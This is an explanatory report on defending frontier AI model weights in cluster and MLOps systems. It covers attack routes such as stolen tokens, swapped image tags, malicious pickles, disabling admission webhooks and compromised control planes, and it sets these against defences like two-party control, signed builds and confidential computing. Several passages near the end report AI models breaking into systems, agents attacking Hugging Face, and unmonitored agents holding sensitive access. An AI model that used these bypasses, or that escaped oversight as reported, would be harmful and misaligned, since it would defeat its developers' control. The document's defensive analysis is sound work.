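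IBM's research describes attack scenarios for three platforms. In Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, the attacker tricks a data scientist into granting an access token and uses it to download the models. In Google Cloud's Vertex AI, the attacker takes a token from an engineer's workstation, exports the models to cloud storage and downloads them. In BigML, the attacker uses an access key left in public source code to steal private datasets rather than models. BigML's keys had no expiry date, so a forgotten one could work for years.

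Hawkins's follow-up study extended the work to MLflow and SageMaker, where an attacker needed different permissions. For MLflow, a username and password found in a data scientist's notebook were enough to list the models and download their files. For SageMaker, the attacker needed both read access to the service and permission to read files in Amazon's storage service, where the weights were. A company that kept those two permissions separate would have stopped a thief who had only the SageMaker login.

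Hawkins also replaced pickle models on SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning with versions that ran code, and gained a command shell on the machine that served the model. On SageMaker, this required permission to read and write the stored files, so the attacker could already copy that model. The attack added access to the serving machine, including its credentials and the data customers sent it.

*Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on these systems, describes the platforms as vulnerable to adversaries with valid credentials. But the platforms mostly worked as intended by letting an authorised user download a model, so a software update can't fix the problem. The company has to decide which accounts should be able to download weights, and in many companies every data scientist on the project probably can. The studies do not show that anyone could copy a frontier model this way.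 Its weights are far larger than those of a typical company model, and its developer may keep them out of such platforms.

### Speed, reach and traces

The table compares what an attacker can do with control of each system. It assumes, as before, that nodes accept any image and that the serving account can read the weights.

| What the attacker controls | When the change takes effect | Which nodes it reaches | Trace |
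|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | At the next release, or at once if the attacker can start one | Every node that receives the release | Build logs and a new digest, as for a normal release |
| Container registry, with tags | When a node next downloads the image | Often new nodes first; any node where a pod restarts if the policy is to check every time | A registry upload; the deployment description does not change |
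| Container registry, with digests | Never, except that missing images stop new pods | None | Failed downloads |
| Base image or package cache | At the next build that uses it | Every node that receives that build | A change in the cache, followed by a normal release |
| Model catalogue, edit access | When a server next loads the model | Servers that use that record | An edited record |
| Model registry with storage access | At once | None; the attacker downloads the files directly | A download under a valid login |

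An attacker has to affect many nodes to disrupt a service, but can copy the weights from a single node that holds them. Companies often release new software to a few machines first to catch faults early, which limits the harm from a bad release. However, a malicious program in that release may have read the weights on the first machine before the company catches it.

A model registry with storage access is especially hard to defend because theft through it can be quick and hard to trace. The theft involves no new software, so image signatures, digests and admission rules can't stop it. Hawkins suggests searching SageMaker's logs for an account that lists the models, reads their descriptions and downloads files within 24 hours, but a data scientist's normal work might produce the same pattern. MLflow operators may lack the records for such a search unless they add logging options when they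 start the server.

A swapped tag is easier to detect than a compromised pipeline. The deployment description still specifies the same tag, so reading it won't reveal the swap. But Kubernetes records the image digest in the status of each running pod, and a company can compare those digests with the ones its pipeline produced. This comparison won't expose a compromised pipeline, because the malicious image's digest matches the one the pipeline recorded.

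## The first view: guard these systems as strictly as the weights

The control plane must be able to put new programs on the nodes that hold the weights, or it couldn't repair or update the inference server. People who hold the first view conclude that a company can't remove this ability and still have a working cluster, so it should put the control plane, the pipeline and the registries inside the trust boundary and protect them as strictly as the storage that holds the weights.

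Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) is an early and unusually broad statement of this position. Anthropic called for two-party control on every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, so that one person's request takes effect only after a second person approves it. Nobody would have standing access to production systems. Engineers would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic compared this arrangement to a vault that two people open with two keys, and argued that even young AI companies could manage it.

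This approach needs no new technology, which is part of its appeal. Google has long protected its users' data in a similar way. According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, the aim is that no employee acting alone can reach the data without authorisation, either directly or indirectly by deploying a program that opens it. When it first published the design, Google (2019) also counted stolen credentials as an insider risk.

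In December 2024, a minor component took down almost all of OpenAI's services for about four hours. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison (2024) in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, OpenAI had deployed a new telemetry service, which collects data on how systems are running. Its configuration made every node in each cluster perform resource-intensive Kubernetes API operations, and the load took down the control plane in most of the large clusters. This was an accident that affected availability, and Willison does not report any exposure of weights. But few people would count a telemetry service among the systems that protect the weights, and a malicious release through the same channel could have reached the same nodes.

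### Separate clusters and accounts

A company can reduce the number of systems it has to guard by running the nodes that hold weights in their own cluster. Namespaces in one cluster share an API server, an etcd database and often the nodes. A separate cluster has its own API server and etcd, so even an account with unlimited rights in the company's general cluster has no rights in the cluster that holds the weights. In the release-bot example, moving model-server to its own cluster would also stop a thief who starts a privileged pod in the general cluster, whereas moving it to a separate namespace would not.

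The separation has to extend to the systems that manage the clusters. Someone who administers a cloud account containing both clusters can usually change either one, or attach a disk from one to their own machine. The weight cluster therefore needs its own cloud account with few administrators. A pipeline that deploys to both clusters would reconnect them, and so would a shared container registry if deployments refer to images by tag. Most companies will keep a single login service for all staff, and that service then carries the same trust as the weights.

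This arrangement costs money because accelerators are expensive and a team can't easily borrow idle ones from a cluster it isn't allowed to use. Each extra cluster also needs its own upgrades, certificates and backups, and a neglected separate cluster could be less secure than a well-maintained shared one.

### Narrow roles and a second person

Inside the weight cluster, very few accounts should be able to create workloads, change them or run commands in them. An on-call engineer may only need to read logs and delete a stuck pod, which the controllers then replace. A custom role can grant those two permissions without the other permissions in the built-in "edit" role.

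Companies often grant broad roles because the person asking does not know which narrow one would be enough. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, a tool for this problem. An employee searches for the resource they need, and a language model (GPT-4 at the time) suggests a specific role that covers it, which people then check. A policy for each resource determines who must approve the request, and access to storage that contains model weights requires more than one approver. Grants for sensitive resources expire unless renewed.

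Anthropic uses a comparable system, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires. A thief who takes over one employee's account would still have to deceive or compromise a second employee.

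Both companies describe approval for access to the weights or their storage. The thief in the release-bot example never requests that access, because permission to create a deployment already includes it. Two-party control can stop this theft only if the company also applies it to permission to create workloads, edit roles, change admission rules and alter the key management service's policy.

That works for people but not for the pipeline's account, which is automated and may deploy many times a day. If a person had to approve every deployment, they would probably start approving them out of habit. Instead, the second person has to approve each change when someone proposes it, before the pipeline deploys it.

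### Reviewed changes and signed builds

At Google, the owners of a system must approve changes to it. A review rule like this has to cover configuration as well as code, because a one-line edit to a deployment description can replace the inference server.

Signed commits make the rule harder to evade. Developers sign each change with a private key, and the platform rejects changes without a valid signature. In Hawkins's attack on a SageMaker training job, a stolen token was enough to edit the project's code. If the platform had required signatures, the attacker would also have needed a developer's signing key, which a company can keep on a physical device. A signature identifies the key used but does not show that the change is safe, so someone still has to read it. The platform's administrators can normally switch off both rules, so their accounts belong inside the trust boundary too.

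Review is weakest for third-party code. Google checks that an imported library is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but often has no equivalent review of each change the library's developers make.

The next control covers the step from reviewed source to finished program. Google's build system runs in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request the builds. For each build, it produces a signed provenance certificate that includes the dependencies, build settings and hashes of the resulting files. An image built on an engineer's laptop has no such certificate, and an image altered after the build no longer matches its certificate.

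Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an open specification for this kind of record, and Google contributed the main ideas of its own system to it. SLSA sets three levels of requirements for builds. The lowest requires only a provenance record, and the middle one requires a hosted build service to sign it. At the highest level, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps. A malicious build step, such as the compromised pipeline job described earlier, can put bad code into the image at any level, but at the highest level it cannot forge the record of the source and instructions that produced the image.

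In 2023, Anthropic called SLSA and NIST's Secure Software Development Framework the gold standard for this work. It argued that together they would give every deployed AI system a chain of custody back to its developer, and that producing and deploying a model is almost identical to building and deploying software.

The comparison fits the inference server better than it fits the model. Researchers change training code constantly, often to see what happens, and requiring a reviewer to approve each experiment in advance would badly slow the work. Google makes an exception for iterative development of machine-learning code because, it says, such work does not lend itself well to human review before deployment. It says it uses other controls instead but does not describe them. Research clusters also hold weights, including those of unreleased models, so the exception applies to some of the machines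 that most need protection.

### How Google checks a program before it starts

The last control checks, when a program is deployed, that it came from reviewed source code. Google's version is the best documented. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Borg, the company's internal cluster manager, lets Google launch more than 4 billion containers a week.

Every program on Borg runs under a service identity, much like a Kubernetes service account, and uses it to request data. Only the employees responsible for a service may deploy jobs under its identity. Google also uses Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), which checks the software as well as the person.

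Each service has a policy that defines which code and configuration may run under its identity. The default policy has these requirements:

- Provenance must link the image to human-readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code must come from a specified place in the company's source repository, which generally means that a colleague has reviewed it.
- Any configuration supplied at deployment, including command-line options, must have gone through the same review.

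An engineer who wants to change the policy has to submit that change for review as well.

When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller, Borg Prime, consults BAB. If the job meets the policy, Borg Prime issues it a certificate to prove its identity to other services and starts it. Otherwise, Borg does not start the job, even if the person who submitted it has permission to deploy.

The release-bot theft would fail at this point. The attacker's program has no provenance from the approved build system, so BAB would reject a request that Kubernetes would have accepted. Submitting the genuine inference image with options that make it copy its files elsewhere would also fail, because nobody has reviewed those options. The attacker would have to get a malicious change past a reviewer or take over BAB, Borg Prime or the build system.

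Google left its control plane with the power to choose software. Borg Prime starts every job and issues the certificates, so whoever controls it can presumably give any program any identity. Google guards against this with strict automated requirements and additional manual controls on access to the systems that enforce BAB.

BAB also checks running jobs at least once a day, because a policy may have changed since a job began. If a job no longer complies, BAB alerts the service's owners but doesn't stop the job. Services without sensitive data may have looser policies, and in rare cases a service with an approved exception may turn BAB off.

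Google acknowledges that its uniform systems made this easier. Most of its teams already shared one source repository, one review process, one build system and one way to deploy. An AI company that trains with Slurm, runs experiments on Ray and serves customers from Kubernetes would have to add an equivalent check to each.

### Signature checks on Kubernetes and how attackers can avoid them

Kubernetes does not check by default who built or signed an image. *Kube Policies BinauthZ*, from the payments company Block, points out that a cluster can therefore have well-configured workloads and still run untrusted code. Block extended its admission control service to verify image signatures and the signed records that come with them. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust*, which introduced a similar product, adds that if a company controls deployment only by identity, an insider with permission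 to deploy can bypass the pipeline and its tests.

In the Google Cloud product, each step of the pipeline can use its own key to sign a statement about the image, such as that the approved system built it or that a scanner found no known flaws in it. The policy lists the statements an image needs. An attacker who takes over the scanner therefore still lacks the build system's signature. Lees and Chuvakin recommend starting with a trial mode that only logs what the policy would have blocked. Google's teams found that they spent more time fixing problems than preventing them when they stayed in this mode, so new projects now usually start with enforcement.

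A signature check on images does not stop several of the attacks in the previous sections. The table lists those attacks and the control that would help against each, assuming an ordinary cluster whose nodes accept any software.

| Attack | Does an image signature check at admission stop it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| New deployment with an unsigned image | Yes | |
| New deployment with a signed image and a different command | No | Review of configuration, as at Google |
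| Command in a running container | No | Few accounts with that permission, and none with nodes/proxy |
| Pod written directly into etcd | No | Access to etcd for the API server only |
| Static pod placed on a node | No | Strict control of tools that write to nodes |
| Malicious code added during the build | No, if the pipeline signs the result | Isolated builds with provenance |
| Download of the weights with a valid login | No | Two-party control on storage |

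A company could easily miss the second attack, in which a pod's description overrides the command that an image normally runs. If a signed image contains a command shell, as many do, an attacker can use it to run commands of their choice. The signature remains valid because the image has not changed. Google avoids this by requiring review of command-line options, and a company that copied only the image check would lack that protection.

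Critics of this view also point out that a cluster administrator can disable the signature check by deleting the admission webhook or exempting a namespace from it. Kubernetes does not send changes to webhook configurations to the webhooks themselves, so the check can't block its own removal. One reply is to put the policy outside the cluster administrator's control. Lees and Chuvakin recommend separate cloud projects for the deployment policy, the list of parties that may sign, and the signatures, so that different people can control each one. On a self-managed cluster, the administrator may still be able to disconnect the check altogether. The company can at least require a second person for such a change and raise an alarm when the webhook disappears.

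A check may also fail open, letting everything through when it breaks. Kubernetes operators choose, for each webhook, whether to accept or reject requests when the webhook does not respond. If they accept, an attacker can try to overload the webhook and then submit a pod. If they reject, a fault in the webhook stops new pods across the cluster, possibly including the pods that would repair it. Many operators therefore exempt some system namespaces, and an attacker who can create pods there avoids the check. For a cluster that holds weights, rejecting is the better choice, and the exempt namespaces need to be guarded as strictly as the webhook. Google seems to have chosen to reject, since it says a failure of BAB could block deployments.

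Another gap is programs that never pass through the API server, such as static pods or containers started through the runtime's socket. Google's link between the check and the certificate would help, because a program started outside Borg would presumably receive no certificate and could not request the weights from storage. But it would not protect weights already in memory on the same machine. Supporters of the first view would reply that only a few heavily guarded tools and people should be able to write to those nodes. The reply is sound, but it adds more systems to an already large boundary.

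### Emergency access

During an outage, a company may not want to wait for code review. Google lets developers override BAB in an emergency, when they may need to run unreviewed code. The developer must give a justification. BAB logs the job with a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service identity.

An attacker with a stolen credential could use the same override and enter a plausible justification. Google's safeguards would reveal this, but the program would already be running. Finding out afterward may be enough for most misuse, since a company can undo a bad release or discipline an employee who looked at private data. But nobody can recall stolen weights, so the security team would have to read the alert and stop the job before the copy left the network. This is one reason developers are also interested in limits on outbound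 traffic.

A company can keep the override but make it less dangerous for weights. Many emergencies require returning to an earlier version, which has already passed every check and needs no override. When new code is necessary, a second person could approve it within minutes if someone is always on call. Google lets the owners of a service restrict its data to jobs that meet particular BAB requirements. If the weight storage and the key service applied such a rule, a job that used the override could run but not fetch the weights. A repair to the inference server would then need review before the server could load a model, so some outages would last longer.

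The OpenAI outage of 2024 was a harder case because the control plane itself had failed. A pipeline that deploys through the API server can't deliver a fix while the API server is down. Someone needs another way in, such as an administrator's login to the control plane's own machines, and that login bypasses every check described here. Companies can keep such credentials sealed, require two people to open them, raise an alarm on every use and replace them afterwards. These precautions are reasonable, but they depend on emergencies being rare, because if engineers use the emergency route every week, an attacker's use of it will look normal.

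### What AI developers say they do

OpenAI's most detailed public description of its research environment dates from June 2024 and may be out of date. The environment ran on Kubernetes in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Role-based rules limited what each workload could do, and admission policies limited container privileges and network access. Some riskier tasks ran under gVisor, a container runtime that adds isolation. OpenAI restricted who could create or trigger its infrastructure pipelines and who could access the machines that ran them. Merging code into the deployment branch required approval from several people. OpenAI said that research sometimes required exceptions, which it offset with other controls. It did not mention checking signatures on container images.

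The controls in Anthropic's May 2025 report belong to its ASL-3 Security Standard, which it activated for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The standard aims to stop most attackers from stealing the weights, but it doesn't cover some sophisticated insiders or governments that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic counted more than 100 controls. For repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, it required signed commits, additional reviews of some changes, and a designated team to own the most critical files. It also listed a build pipeline that verifies signatures under SLSA, but it didn't give a SLSA level or say whether its clusters reject unsigned images.

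The six attack routes Anthropic identified include compromised libraries, build systems and cloud providers. Anthropic also required outside partners that host its models to have approval controls for model deployments, which is close to the first view. But the two-party control it described for its own staff covered only access to model weights, whereas in 2023 it called for such control over every system that trains, hosts or deploys a model. It may have applied the rule more widely than it disclosed.

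The same report describes an attempt to limit the work that reviews require. Anthropic used its Claude models to assist with routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, and to speed up repeat reviews after minor updates. By August 2026, it also used automated review to check infrastructure code before merging. An automated reviewer can read every change, which people often can't. But the security of the weights then depends on the reviewer too, and an attacker could try to mislead it through the text of a change.

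In 2026, both companies had a new reason to tighten these systems, because their own models could now break into computers and some had done so during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists theft of weights alongside the risk that the company's models might hack their way out of its systems. In an effort that began in April, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. It also retired shared internal services and old configurations, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features.

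OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports similar changes after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing privileges and redrew trust boundaries in its research environment. It designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to other internal networks. The changes caused delays, and in August a significant number of workloads for Astra, its most capable model, and for other cyber-related work were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to the new environment.

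Both companies treated shared services and automated accounts as routes to their most sensitive systems, which supports the first view's premise. Their earlier controls also appear to have left too much access in place. Anthropic had described two-party control and time-limited permissions in 2025 but still had standing access to remove a year later. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's August 2026 risk report also covers an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Such agents undermine a list of approved accounts, whether or not those resources included weights.

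Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In October 2026 it added platform security and the physical security of data centres to that goal, citing the growth of its own data centres. An AI company that runs its own machines has to secure its own control plane instead of trusting a cloud provider's.

In September 2026, Anthropic also completed a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, according to its *Previous goals*. In May, the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but after the prototype it said it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. Anthropic mostly measured how much the security measures reduced productivity, and did not focus on the physical security that such an environment would need.

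Google's accounts of BAB discuss user data and other sensitive information but do not mention model weights or Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. BAB applies to all services on Borg, so it may well cover some systems that hold the Gemini weights, but the exception for machine-learning code makes this harder to judge.

### What outsiders have checked

Nearly everything in these accounts comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic both cite independent ISO 27001 certification, which covers how an organisation manages information security, and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accounting firm tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period. These are useful evidence that a company does much of what it claims. But the auditor tests the controls the company puts in scope, and neither standard specifically requires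 checking whether an account that can create pods can read model weights. OpenAI's framework lists encryption, logging and multi-party approval for unreleased weights, but nothing specific on orchestration or deployment systems.

In 2024, OpenAI said that existing compliance standards would need adjusting to cover the protection of weights. It had hired an outside consultancy to try to break into its research environment. Anthropic commissioned audits of the initial design of its ASL-3 controls, which it said produced important suggestions for improvement, and it regularly brings in penetration testers. A design audit can find a missing control, but it can't show that the finished system has no bypasses. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it still had exceptions and bypasses to resolve.

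Outside scrutiny grew in 2026, though mostly on questions other than how these systems are guarded. Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models, of the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. Since April, Anthropic's policy has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request external review of the company's risk reports. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says its framework covers the protection of weights. Publishing a framework lets outsiders hold a company to its promises, but it does not test the cluster's security.

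Companies have good reasons to withhold details. Anthropic redacts parts of its security plans to avoid informing attackers, and OpenAI keeps its detection methods private. They could still publish the outcome of a realistic test. An outside team could start with one ordinary deployment credential, spend several weeks trying to reach the weights, and report how far it got without explaining how the defences work. None of the companies' accounts described here includes such a result.

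## The second view: make weight-holding machines refuse unapproved software

The first view is to keep attackers away from the control plane, which can still start any program beside the weights. People who hold the second view want to remove that ability. They would keep the weights encrypted until a machine has proved that it is running approved software, and build the machine to reject everything else. An attacker who took over the API server could then shut the model down but could not read its weights.

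If such machines work as intended, a company has to guard far fewer systems as strictly as the weights. On an ordinary cluster, etcd, admission webhooks, backups, monitoring tools and deployment accounts can each expose the weights. Once the nodes can refuse unapproved software, the company mainly depends on the processor, the software inside the protected environment, the people who approve that software and the service that releases the decryption key.

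The approach also suits companies that rent managed Kubernetes. The cloud provider runs the control plane, so the AI company can't review its code or require two people to approve a change to it. Asad and colleagues argue that, for this reason, a design that requires a trusted control plane would exclude most production Kubernetes deployments.

Emergency access also becomes less dangerous. During an outage like OpenAI's in 2024, engineers may need administrator rights on the control plane with no time for review. If those rights can't be used to get the weights, the company can grant them quickly.

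RAND strongly recommends this kind of hardware protection for models that need SL4 or SL5. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list RAND's conditions: the hardware must resist physical attacks, keep the encryption key inside the protected environment, and run only audited and signed code there. The first condition is hard to meet, because researchers with physical access have already defeated some current hardware.

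### From a measured start to decrypted weights

Most of these designs use a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host's software never holds. The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a host, can start and stop it but finds only encrypted data in its memory. The weights reach it in five steps:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor's security hardware hashes its firmware, operating system kernel and initial files. The result is the launch measurement, which changes if anyone alters this software.
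2. Software inside the machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and requests an attestation report. The report contains the launch measurement and a hash of the public key. Some designs also include a hash of the execution policy, the rules on which containers and actions the machine will allow. The hardware signs the report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. A key service checks the signature and compares the report with the values it expects.
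4. If they match, the service encrypts the decryption key for the weights with the machine's public key and sends it back.
5. The machine recovers the key with its private key, fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them in protected memory. The execution policy continues to apply for as long as the machine runs.

The control plane can carry all these messages without learning the key, because the private key never leaves the virtual machine. The hypervisor and anyone who copies the encrypted file can't learn the key either. In the release-bot example, the key service gave the key to any program running as model-server. Here, the attacker's program would also need a report showing approved software, which an ordinary node can't produce.

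The key must not pass through a Kubernetes Secret. Asad and colleagues point out that the API server can always read Secrets, even when a company encrypts them in etcd or in a code repository.

Where the key service runs determines who else the arrangement keeps out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the cloud provider's own key service the most convenient choice, but an attacker who takes over the company's cloud administrator account can change the service's policy. Running the service on the company's own machine avoids this, but the company must then build it securely and get the attestation checks right. RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 effectively require the service to run inside the protected environment. For particularly risky models, a company could also keep the key service offline except when an inference server needs to load the weights.

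The protection must also cover the accelerator, because the weights end up there. NVIDIA's H100 and later graphics processors (GPUs) have a confidential mode that protects their memory, encrypts data sent from the main processor and produces a separate attestation. With other accelerators, a company can let only the protected environment use the connection to the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this is not fully secure, because data crosses that connection unencrypted.

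### Parma and the execution policy

An attestation report signed at startup doesn't cover what the host does afterwards. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could exploit this. The host starts the expected containers, waits until they have received the secret data, and then loads another container that lets the attacker in. The report was accurate when the hardware signed it, so it passes the key service's check.

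Parma, from Microsoft's Azure Research group, deals with this by limiting what the host can request later. In this kind of container service, software on the host downloads images and sends instructions to an agent inside the virtual machine, and the agent starts the containers. Parma's agent checks each instruction against an execution policy before carrying it out.

The policy covers 17 kinds of action. To create a container, the host must supply a command, environment variables, a working directory and storage mounts that the policy allows. The policy also governs starting another process in a running container, sending signals to a program, reading logs and requesting debugging information. It can also record earlier actions, for example to stop the host from attaching a second disk at a location already in use.

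Container images consist of layers of files, and the agent checks each layer's hash and the order in which the host combines the layers. The file system keeps checking the data as the container reads it, so the host can't change an image after it has passed the agent's checks.

The host also delivers the policy to the virtual machine and could try to deliver a lax one. However, the policy's hash goes into a field of the attestation report that nobody can change after startup, and the virtual machine checks the policy against that hash. If the hash differs from the one a key service is configured to accept, the service will withhold the key.

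Johnson and colleagues argue by induction that the containers stay secure, whatever the host does:

- The system starts in a secure state, because the hardware has measured its software and its policy.
- From any secure state, the policy allows only actions that lead to another secure state.
- Every later state is therefore secure, regardless of how many actions the host requests or in what order.

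The argument depends on the policy being strict enough, because the attestation hardware cannot check whether the policy's rules are wise. If a policy let the host open a command shell in the inference container, an attacker could use the shell to copy the weights, and the attestation would still be valid. Johnson and colleagues accept this limit and say that users must check that the policy treats their data acceptably.

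A strict policy also stops attackers from changing the command an approved image runs, or from running a command in a container that has already started. Image signature checks miss both attacks.

This precision makes updates more work. A new release changes the layer hashes, which changes the policy and its hash. Someone must then configure the key service to accept the new policy hash before the release can load the weights.

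### C8s and the signed list

C8s, the Kubernetes design by Asad and colleagues, is more flexible. A company can fix the permitted images in the measured configuration, as in Parma, but Asad and colleagues say this scales poorly across many short-lived workloads. The company can instead put a public key in the configuration, and the machine will accept any image signed with the matching private key. New releases then need only a signature, but the company has to trust whoever holds the private key.

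By default, C8s runs each pod in its own confidential virtual machine, and an agent inside it makes these checks before the image loads. C8s can also run a whole node as one confidential virtual machine. In that mode, a container runtime plugin checks the digest of each new container's image against the signed list. The node keeps its own copy of the list, so the plugin can reject a container without contacting the control plane.

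A certificate service, which runs in a confidential virtual machine of its own, checks the attestation reports and arranges the release of keys. It authorises a release only under three conditions:

- The virtual machine's launch measurement is on the approved list, and its firmware is recent enough.
- The digest of the container image matches the signed policy.
- The rules for this particular key allow its release to this combination of measurement and image.

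Without the rule for each key, any approved program could request the key to the weights. For example, a logging tool may be allowed to run but has no reason to decrypt a model. In the recommended setup, the owner of the weights operates a separate service that verifies the attestation and encrypts the key for the pod, so the certificate service never holds the key in readable form.

Asad and colleagues list the attacks they expect from a compromised control plane and what prevents each one. The table gives their claims rather than the results of an independent test.

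| What the control plane tries | What prevents it in C8s |
|---|---|
| Schedule a malicious container beside the workload | The node rejects the image because its digest is not on the signed list |
| Leak secrets through environment variables | Keys go only to attested pods and stay in encrypted memory |
| Add a malicious node to the cluster | The node can't produce a valid attestation report |
| Read traffic between pods | The pods encrypt all traffic, and the control plane has no valid certificate |
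| Intercept traffic by posing as a pod | Both sides need certificates that only attested pods can get |

Asad and colleagues conclude that a compromised control plane could only deny service, for example by ending pods or refusing to schedule them.

### An extra container beside the model

Suppose an attacker controls the API server and wants to run a program next to the inference server. They edit the deployment to add a second container to every serving pod. The request passes through the controllers, the scheduler and the kubelet to the container runtime on each node.

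In an ordinary cluster, the runtime starts the attacker's container, which can reach the weights through the pod's storage or service account.

In a C8s cluster with node-level protection, everything happens the same way until the runtime receives the request. The plugin then finds that the digest is not on the list and rejects the container before any of its code runs. The rejection appears in the control plane as a container that never started. With pod-level protection, the agent inside the pod's virtual machine rejects the image instead.

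The attacker could try to avoid the check by moving the pod to an ordinary node. C8s allows such nodes in the same cluster, but pods on them get no certificate or decryption key, so the weights stay encrypted.

They could also attack the check itself. C8s installs the plugin as a DaemonSet, a Kubernetes object that runs one copy of a pod on every node, and the control plane can normally delete such objects. The node must refuse all new containers if the plugin is missing, or the attacker could remove the plugin and then start unapproved containers.

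The attacker has a better chance with an image that is already on the list. As with signature checks, the digest still matches if the attacker changes the command. With node-level protection, pods share one operating system kernel, and Asad and colleagues warn that wrong security settings can let one pod read another's memory. The control plane writes those settings. Commands run inside the live inference container also bypass the check.

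Checking digests alone therefore does not support the claim that a compromised control plane can only deny service, at least when the protection is at the node level. The node also needs rules on commands and privileges, like those in Parma.

*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds such rules to the node. The system first lets a new node accept the privileged pods it needs for storage and networking, then triggers an irreversible switch called a privilege fuse. From then on, the node rejects any pod that requests privileged mode or access to the host's network or files, even after a restart. In the paper's test, the node refused a pod that requested the host's network, and a second attempt to trigger the fuse had no effect.

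By default, the modified kubelet also refuses to run commands in containers. Pods can opt out, so the key service has to check for that option before it releases a key. The attestation includes a hash of the pod's description, which covers its images, commands and environment variables, so changing a command changes the hash.

### A small trusted loader

An inference server is a large program with many outside libraries, and its developers change it often. If the whole server runs inside the protected environment, each release needs approval and a flaw in any library could expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose protecting a much smaller program, which they call a model loader and invoker. It decrypts the weights, loads them into the accelerator and runs the model. Because it works with many models and contains no secrets of its own, it should rarely need to change.

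In June 2025, Anthropic described how it was applying this idea. Most of its inference server would run outside the protected environment, where developers could change it freely. The loader would run on a separate virtual machine and appear to the rest of the server as a "virtual accelerator", which could receive encrypted data and run calculations without letting the rest of the server read the decrypted weights.

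The loader also accepts only reviewed and signed programs for the accelerator. Otherwise, an attacker could submit a program that returns the model's parameters as its output.

In this design, the extra container would start normally. It would run beside the untrusted part of the server, where there are no readable weights, and at most it could send requests to the loader, as the server does. The cluster doesn't need to reject unknown software, because that software never shares a machine with the decrypted weights. Operators could keep using ordinary Kubernetes tools and debugging methods outside the loader.

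Anthropic's version keeps fewer people away from the weights than C8s is meant to. Methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so Anthropic said it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centres. Someone who controlled a provider's hypervisor might therefore still reach the weights, although Anthropic's own Kubernetes administrators could not do so through the cluster.

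### Drawing the boundary around a node, a pod or a cluster

The table compares four places to draw the trust boundary. Constellation, a system from the company Edgeless Systems, puts it around a whole cluster.

| Boundary | What runs in the same protected environment as the weights | Is the control plane outside? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | Only the loader | Yes | Reviewers must approve every program for the accelerator |
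| Pod | The containers of one pod | Yes | Each pod needs its own virtual machine, and pods can't share a GPU |
| Node | All the node's pods and system agents | Yes | Only the operating system separates the pods |
| Cluster | The same as for a node | No | Unavailable on managed Kubernetes |

A boundary around the cluster solves a different problem from the others. Constellation hides the control plane and the worker nodes from the cloud provider by running them in confidential virtual machines. But an attested API server still carries out commands sent with a valid administrator credential, even a stolen one, so the company would also need the controls of the first view.

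Asad and colleagues recommend the node boundary for clusters that serve one company and need high throughput, because several pods can then share a GPU. With a pod boundary, confidential mode ties each GPU, or each hardware partition of one, to a single virtual machine. This limit matters for small models, but a very large model usually occupies all the GPUs on a machine, so its developer would lose little by dedicating them to one pod.

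For such a model, the pod boundary is probably the better choice, because monitoring agents, storage drivers and network software can then run outside the virtual machine that holds the weights. Under a node boundary, they run inside it, and a flaw in any of them might expose the weights.

The extra virtual machines use memory and slow pod startup. Yang and colleagues measured about 2,075 megabytes of overhead per pod for Confidential Containers, an open-source project that gives every pod its own virtual machine. Their own system, which puts many pods in one virtual machine, needed about 2 megabytes for each additional pod, plus 793 megabytes for the node. Its pods took 6.25 seconds to start, compared with 8.85 for Confidential Containers.

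These figures come from idle test pods, and Yang and colleagues were comparing their own product with a rival. The memory savings would help a company that runs hundreds of small services. An inference server for a large model may use hundreds of gigabytes, so 2 GB more would hardly matter. Their system doesn't yet include GPUs in its attestation, so it can't protect a model served on them.

### What companies have deployed

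Johnson and colleagues report that Parma underlies Confidential Containers on Azure Container Instances, Microsoft's service for running containers without managing a cluster. This is good evidence that execution policies can work in production, although the service is much simpler than a cluster for serving a frontier model.

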